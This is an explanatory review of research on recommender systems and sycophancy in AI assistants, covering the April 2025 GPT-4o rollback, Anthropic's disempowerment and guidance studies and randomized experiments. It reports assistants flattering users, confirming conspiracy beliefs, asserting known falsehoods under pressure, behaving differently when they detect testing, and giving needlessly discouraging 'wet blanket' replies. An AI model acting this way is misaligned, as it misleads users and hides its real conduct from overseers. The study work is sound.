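Researchers need human participants to study persuasion, because automated accounts have no opinions to change. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total. The first experiment was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage.

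In the first three experiments, each person watched up to five videos, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. People answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

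Slanting the recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. People choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, so much of this change reflects the mix of videos offered.

Opinions barely moved, although the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and their opinions did not detectably differ between the two. The side the videos took did have a small effect on moderates, so the surveys could detect persuasion.

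Opinions about the minimum wage are different from tastes in videos, but one comparison comes close to testing taste. Among moderates who got balanced recommendations, those who started with a conservative video later chose liberal videos about as often as those who started with a liberal one. However, one video is a weak treatment, and the recommendations did not adapt to anyone's viewing history. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or on a small group of susceptible people.

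#### A loop through the accounts people follow

Gauthier and colleagues found larger changes in the seven-week experiment on X described earlier. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their views on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

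The switch also changed whom people followed. By the end, 11.7% of those on the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was about 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group's. This is a complete feedback loop, in which ranking changed what people saw, which changed whom they followed, which then changed what they saw later.

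People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept following the same kinds of accounts, and their opinions did not change significantly. A null result from switching an algorithm off is therefore poor evidence that switching it on had no effect. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, and so may react differently to the same posts.

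It is unclear whether the experiment changed what people wanted. The new followers may have acquired a taste for conservative commentary, or they may have had that taste already and found accounts to suit it. They may also not have bothered to unfollow anyone. Given the shift in opinions, some people probably changed their minds, but someone can become more critical of aid to Ukraine without wanting to read more about it.

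### What exploration uncovered

A system can also be wrong about people because it never tests its low estimates. Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2023) tested this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, on a short-video platform with billions of users. A standard live experiment would have missed most of the effect, because both groups of users draw on the same videos, so a video that exploration made popular would also spread to the comparison group. The researchers therefore randomly divided both the users and the videos, and showed each group of users only the videos assigned to it.

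For one group, the platform reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these places and competed in the ordinary ranking. Su and colleagues counted only the responses that came afterwards, so the extra showings could not inflate the result directly.

| Positive responses after the help ended | Time allowed | Increase in videos reaching this level |
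|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

About 50% more of these videos became major successes than would have without the help. If the ordinary system had been right to pass over them, most should have lost their audience once the help ended. The system had in effect been failing to show videos that users would have liked, as in the earlier example of an item that gets no clicks in its first 20 showings and never appears again.

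However, the increase overstates how many existing videos the system had misjudged. Creators in the exploration group responded by making more videos that found an audience, which widened the gap between the groups over time. People also have limited time, so some of the new successes probably took viewers from other videos.

To test whether variety was linked to satisfaction, Su and colleagues reduced variety by hiding a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The daily number of users who had a satisfying session fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos and as the weeks passed. A model estimated satisfaction by predicting how users would answer a survey.

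#### Using the system's own uncertainty

Reserving places for new videos is a blunt form of exploration. Su and colleagues also tested a ranking model that explores most where it is least sure. For each user and video, the model estimates a score and a variance:

variance = σ² × φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here φ is a list of numbers summarising the user and the video, Σ accumulates the same information from past cases, and σ² sets the overall scale. The variance is small when the model has seen many similar cases. The system ranks each video by a random draw from the range of plausible scores. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that the user will finish one video, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a 48% chance for another, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ranking by the best estimate would always put the first video on top, but ranking by random draws puts the second on top about 35%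 of the time, which gives the system a chance to learn whether its estimate for the second video was too low.

In a six-week test, this change raised positive responses to new videos by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users also responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. These gains are small, but they came from changing how the system used its estimates, without reserving any places.

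The model was more uncertain about newer and less popular videos, with rank correlations of −0.35 and −0.26. The ordinary ranking did not use this available uncertainty, so it gave a guess about a new video the same weight as an estimate based on millions of views. This is overconfidence in commitment under the definition used here, however well calibrated the scores were.

The model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to how active a user was (correlation 0.02). The system may have predicted equally well for everyone, or its uncertainty estimates may have been too low for people who seldom responded to anything. Su and colleagues scaled the variance to match the disagreement among five versions of the model, not measured errors, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

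The data from exploration also improved the model. In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained one model only on data from users whose recommendations included exploration, and another only on data from users whose recommendations did not. They then used both in the same system, with exploration turned off. The model trained on exploration data had lower uncertainty and satisfied users better, by a margin that kept growing over three months. The gain in satisfaction makes it less likely that uncertainty was lower merely because the model's versions shared the same mistakes.

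Exploration works better in some settings than in others. On Taobao, for example, showing users randomly chosen items failed. A new interest found through exploration also doesn't necessarily mean that tastes have changed, since someone who starts watching pottery videos after seeing her first one may have been ready to enjoy them all along.

### Why weeks cannot settle years

Slow changes are hard to detect in short experiments. Suppose a recommender shifted some taste by 0.002 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the shift would be 0.014, and an experiment would need about 80,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If the shifts accumulated without fading, they would exceed half a standard deviation after five years. If a tenth of the accumulated effect faded each week, the total would never rise above 0.02. A null result after seven weeks is compatible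 with both outcomes.

In its summary of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer to change. Tastes in entertainment might change faster than either, since people have less at stake in them, but none of these experiments measured that.

Running an experiment for longer would not reveal every effect of ranking. A trial on Facebook and Instagram looked for changes in polarisation between two weeks and three months after it began, and found no significant effect. As Milli and colleagues point out, such a trial cannot capture how ranking changes what people post. If angry posts reach more readers, people may write more of them, and those posts then reach users in both groups, so comparing the groups would miss the change however long the trial lasted. How video creators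 responded in Google's experiment suggests that this kind of effect is real, and the researchers could see it only because they had divided the videos as well as the users.

Companies could measure slow changes in individual tastes by keeping a random group of users on unpersonalised recommendations for years, then regularly offering them and everyone else the same wide selection. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, but the result reported earlier is about how many posts they saw, not how their tastes changed.

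## Incident reports and usage records from deployed assistants

Users of AI assistants can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is a more direct signal than a click. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added these ratings to the rewards it used in training and released a model that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Records from Anthropic's assistant, Claude, later showed that users give above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Both companies have since reported much less sycophancy, mostly on tests they designed themselves.

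### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A week after releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had trained, tested and withdrawn the update. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

In training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting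 sycophancy.

As in the earlier Twitter example, changing only the weights can change which option ranks first. A flattering reply could overtake a frank one even if both replies' scores on the individual signals stayed the same.

OpenAI did not publish its weights. It called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once. The ratings therefore likely contributed, but its account does not establish how much. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

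#### The decision to launch

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

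OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. But none of the tests it required before a release measured this behaviour. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

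#### Where the overconfidence lay

OpenAI had evidence that people liked the new model, and it was overconfident in treating this as sufficient evidence that the model was good for them. The company has not published any probabilities from the model or its reward signals, so the incident does not show that either was miscalibrated. Even a signal that predicted every thumbs-up correctly would have rewarded flattery if users tended to approve of it. The live test may also have measured approval accurately, since the people in it probably did like the model.

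OpenAI's live tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had already rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings in the tests partly confirmed that the training had worked. Testing with ten times as many users would have given a more precise estimate of approval, but no better idea of whether people were making worse decisions.

The quality of OpenAI's evidence before the launch is a better sign of overconfidence than the bad launch itself, because a company that is rightly 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten. Only the expert testers noticed the problem, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the ratings. By the rule for acting or asking described earlier, if a bad release does twenty times as much harm as a delay for more tests, a company should launch only when it is more than 95% confident. Ratings and evaluations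 that did not measure sycophancy could hardly justify that much confidence about a risk the company already knew of.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with replies that please people at first and annoy them after a month. It would do less about lasting influence. If an assistant convinces someone that her colleagues are plotting against her, she may stay satisfied with it for years, just as Bob, in the earlier example, rates conspiracy theories highly once he believes them.

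### Potentially harmful conversations in Claude's records

OpenAI's account does not include data on which conversations users approved of. Anthropic has such data for Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used it in *Who's in Charge?* to study how conversations with an assistant might leave people less able to run their own lives. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

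A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the study mainly measured the potential for these three things to happen. Its categories depend on how the assistant and the user behave:

| Potential to distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information |
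| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the assistant to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

The potential for harm does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which can do damage but usually does not. For example, a shy person who asks Claude to write a message to a friend may get exactly the message he wanted.

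#### How common they are

The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the rest.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe categories, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Each of the other two appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An assistant can therefore understand most requests well and still do badly on the personal questions where mistakes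 about what someone wants matter most.

The severe rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. This is a loose standard, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those a human rated as severe. False alarms can also inflate the rate for a rare category. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

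When an assistant might have distorted someone's beliefs, it had usually agreed too readily and had much less often invented facts. In some of the worst cases, users thought that relatives, employers or governments were conspiring against them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Users built on each reply, so the claims tended to grow. Another common problem was false precision about things the assistant could not know, such as what was in a third person's mind.

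#### Signs of actual harm

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a decision. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. The true rates may be higher, because people often don't return to tell an assistant how things turned out.

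In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had written or helped to write, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it soon afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These are unusually clear failures of preference inference, because the person accepted Claude's version of what they wanted to say and realised only after sending it that it was not what they wanted to say.

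Most people who came to believe something false did not express regret. They generally kept believing it, and some ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected. A developer who waited for complaints would therefore learn about unwanted messages much sooner than about false beliefs.

### Which conversations users approve of

To find out how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each category with the share in the whole sample.

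Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all had above-baseline approval. This pattern held in every domain, so subject matter alone does not explain it. Approval was also above baseline when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, but well below baseline when there were signs that the user had made value judgements or taken actions that did not fit their own values.

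The high ratings for conversations with potential distortion are weak evidence that approval is misleading. People may rate a conversation highly because the assistant gave a clear answer when they wanted one, and some of them will have been right to want it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. The ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are stronger evidence, because if the classifier was right about these cases, the users were pleased with conversations that had misled them.

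The low ratings in the last two categories partly reflect how the cases were found. The classifier often identified them by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result still matters for training because it suggests that approval can depend on whether someone gives the rating before or after experiencing the consequences.

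Suppose 1,000 people each rate a message that an assistant drafted for them, and 850 give it a thumbs-up. After sending the message, 200 of the 850 wish they hadn't, but only 10 go back and change their rating. The developer's data will show 84% approval, although only 65% of the users still approve. A preference model trained on these ratings could predict them accurately and still overestimate later approval by 19 percentage points.

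#### What the ratings cannot settle

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Someone in a crisis who has just received a sympathetic reply might be especially likely to press thumbs-up. The comparison could then depend more on who gives ratings than on what most users like.

The records also do not show how the same people would have rated a different reply. Suppose a user asks whether her partner is manipulating her, Claude answers with a firm yes, and she gives a thumbs-up. She might have given the same rating to a reply that pointed out that Claude had heard only one side. Her rating also covers the whole conversation, which makes it even harder to tell what she liked. To learn whether the firm answer affected her rating, researchers would need to assign different replies to people at random.

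Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the researchers could not attribute it to any model. The share also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations cannot fully explain the increase.

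The mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 ratings, 600 are about basic errors and 40 are about conversations with potential for distortion. If a better model makes fewer errors and only 200 people rate them, those 40 conversations would rise from 4% of the ratings to 6.7%, even if neither their content nor their frequency had changed.

### Whether a preference model rewards the same things

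Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affect an assistant only through training. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a preference model would reward replies that took over a user's judgement. Anthropic had trained this model, which was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers started with 3,600 artificial conversations in which the user's last message invited a reply that supported disempowerment, for example by asking Claude what to do. They then instructed a smaller model to behave badly and kept the 360 conversations in which it most often gave such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. A reply counted as supporting it if it simply made a value judgement for the user, but not if it turned the question back to the user's own values.

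The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N replies and selects the highest. As N grows, the selected replies increasingly reflect what the preference model scores highly. Suppose 30% of replies to every prompt were disempowering and N were four. A preference model that always scored disempowering replies lowest would select one only 0.8% of the time, when all four were disempowering. One that always scored them highest would select one 76% of the time, and one whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would do so 30% of the time.

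Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one, in that selecting more strongly for the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. This suggests that the model had not simply picked up users' apparent liking for such conversations. It did not correct for that liking either, even though its training included honesty and harmlessness.

This is only partly reassuring. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so they can't show what happens in ordinary use. Choosing the best of 32 replies also optimises much less strongly than a full training run, which can find replies that the original model would almost never write. The judge was unreliable too. It sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes treated identical advice as acceptable because the assistant had added a phrase like "but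 you know best". The test also doesn't show how well calibrated the preference model was, since it examined only which replies the model preferred.

### What developers changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try models earlier. These changes address the mistake of treating a high approval rating as enough to justify a release.

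Later figures suggest that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic. Wizwand's benchmark table *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main version and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering. Another Wizwand table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, gives preliminary results from live use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The live results are more useful because OpenAI's live tests in April 2025 had provided too little information about sycophancy to reveal the problem.

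OpenAI has also begun to test longer conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of a model released that September, reports on long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. The conversations are about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and graders check every reply against OpenAI's policies. According to OpenAI, the new model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. In spring 2025, the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. The new tests measure compliance with policy in deliberately hard cases, so they don't estimate how often the model is sycophantic in ordinary use.

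#### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

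Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the sample but about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it.

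The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic suggests that staying neutral under pressure is harder for Claude because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic. A user's objection is evidence of what she would like to hear, but it may contain no new evidence about whether her partner is manipulating her. If the assistant changes its verdict without such evidence, it has treated her wish for agreement as a reason to agree. But some objections do contain new facts, so changing the verdict is not always a mistake.

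Related evidence on why assistants give in to users comes from Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), who tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training as an assistant did so to some extent. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the assistant versions gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were less confident in. The later training combines several methods, so these results do not show that human ratings were the cause.

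Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back or gave one-sided accounts. For each conversation, Claude wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for its behaviour. Claude was therefore trained on a judgement of what a good adviser would do, which avoids rewarding replies merely because users like them. The method's success depends on whether the principles, and the model applying them, are right about what is good for the user.

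Anthropic then took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had newer models continue them. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. The choice of conversations may also have exaggerated the difference, because if many of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, they would have been especially difficult for that model.

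### Whether assistants in general have improved

Anthropic also reported a large fall before this study. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a brief assessment of company announcements, records that the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. These percentages can't be compared between companies because each company uses its own definition and test cases.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study by outside researchers, tested 102 models from 17 companies in the same way. The researchers gave the models information about decisions that people were considering, and counted the points each model made for and against the person's initial leaning. Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. Every model also agreed with and flattered people on average. There was no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

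This does not necessarily contradict the companies' figures. A model may stop calling a reckless plan brilliant and still list four reasons in favour of it and two against. Some imbalance may even be appropriate, since people often lean towards the better option. But the result suggests that developers have reduced the most obvious sycophancy without making their assistants neutral about what users already want to do. Vladimir Gubailovsky, writing for the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a less favourable Stanford study, which found that agreeing with users was one of three known weaknesses of language models that had become worse.

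Recent system cards also report mixed results. Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless. Developers usually write system prompts, so this is a different problem from flattering a user, but it shows that a model can give in to one kind of pressure even as developers train it to resist another.

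Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during its behavioural tests. They found that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The published results give little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more frank, a low sycophancy score would overstate how frank the model is with real users. Measurements from live conversations, such as those Anthropic used in its guidance study, avoid most of this problem.

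Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also go too far. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Someone who has thought carefully about leaving her job and wants help with a resignation letter may get a lecture on financial security instead. An assistant that assumes she needs to be talked out of leaving can be as overconfident about what she wants as one that assumes she needs encouragement.

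## Randomised experiments on whether users' approval tracks their interests

Researchers can test what usage records cannot by randomly assigning people to a more or less sycophantic assistant, then measuring both how they rate it and how they fare. People in these experiments usually rated agreeable assistants above critical ones, even when the agreeable ones had made them surer of doubtful judgements. But they did not rate extra-sycophantic assistants above ordinary ones, and the harm ranged from severe to undetectable depending on the task.

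### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The prompts included 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted all of these posters in the wrong, but the models still sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

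The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time, a gap of 48 points. These rates leave out replies that did not clearly take a side. For the typical model, only 885 replies to the advice questions counted, so most replies were probably neither endorsements nor criticisms.

Some endorsements were also hard to recognise. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

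Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that online comments may not reflect real social life, where people are often sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that they agreed no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral judge. They defended comparing it with people who have no stake in the conflict, since many users expect an AI to be neutral. The choice of baseline affects how excessive the models' agreement looks, but not the later experiments, which compared one kind of AI reply with another.

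#### Three experiments

In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. The researchers did not tell them that the forum had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-turn live chat. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

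| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic assistant were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply.

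One experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and another varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. Neither variation changed the effect on people's judgement, so the endorsement itself seems to matter more than its tone or source.

The experiments did not include a neutral assistant or a group without an assistant, so the sycophantic replies may have made people surer, the critical ones may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later compared sycophantic and neutral assistants in an experiment with 1,099 people, described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They report that the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective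 less. This suggests that criticism caused some of the difference in the *Science* experiments, although someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more.

### How much sycophancy people reward

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The baseline had no such instructions. They told the two sycophantic personas to agree, one mildly and one strongly.

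Researchers first tested how well each persona kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them using a persona's feedback.

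| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Respectfulness, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Discussions after which opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
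| Discussions after which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Gain in writing score (0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

All four personas scored between 53% and 54% on a general-knowledge test without pressure, so the large differences in the first row come from giving in to the user, not from knowing less.

People were clearly less satisfied with the objective persona than with the baseline. But the strongly sycophantic persona was 51 percentage points less accurate under pressure than the baseline, and its approval was not detectably higher. Each study had about 50 people per persona, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small gain in approval.

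Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results do not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The results also do not establish that the agreeable personas harmed anyone, because the policy questions had no agreed right answers and the emails may have been too easy for weak feedback to matter. The objective persona more often reduced people's confidence in their opinions, but that could be a benefit on a contested question.

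#### A choice with something at stake

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, also found that participants did not reward extra sycophancy. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either talked to an ordinary assistant, talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, or went straight to the decision.

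After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing their choice might count. They found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less likely to choose it again, though this last difference was marginally significant.

Users' approval seems to stop rising at about the level of sycophancy that ordinary assistants already have. Developers would have little reason to add more, but a franker assistant would lose approval, and training it on user ratings would tend to make it more sycophantic again.

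It is less clear how sycophantic assistants ordinarily are, because researchers mostly use models through APIs, the interfaces meant for software developers, instead of the apps most people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that the apps were generally more sycophantic, with some exceptions. When Klem and Peters described the same conflict from each side, DeepSeek's app told both parties that they were in the right 43% of the time, compared with 82% through its API.

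### Whether decisions get worse

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured whether advice pushed people further towards their initial leaning. The ordinary assistant raised 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened the convergence but did not leave people measurably further apart than they were without a chat.

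Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that AI advice would push people further apart, but it brought them closer together. This is probably because even slanted advice contained facts and counterarguments that people had not considered. People who expect flattery may also discount it, which is consistent with the greater convergence among those who used AI at least weekly.

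*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller experiment, found that sycophancy seriously harmed users' work. It asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in performance. With the highly sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They spent about 47% of their time pursuing mistaken ideas that the highly sycophantic chatbot had confirmed, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one.

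The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy. Some blamed their poor results on how they had phrased their questions. However, the students reported more improvement in the program when they had used the less sycophantic chatbot. A developer would therefore have learned more by asking how the task went than by asking whether the chatbot was helpful.

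Bo and colleagues designed the experiment to elicit the problem. They had students write down their guesses about the program's faults before asking for help, and instructed one chatbot to support those guesses even when they were wrong. A student who asked what was wrong with the program without offering a guess would have received similar help from both chatbots.

The two experiments differ most in how much useful information users received. The ordinary assistant gave slanted advice that still included opposing points, whereas the debugging chatbot often confirmed a student's mistake and helped the student pursue it. The same difference may partly explain the results in *Science*, where the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Moral subject matter alone is a less likely explanation, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between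 moral and other decisions. That evidence is limited, though, because deciding how much money to give a stranger is very different from dealing with a quarrel with a sister.

### Three weeks of advice

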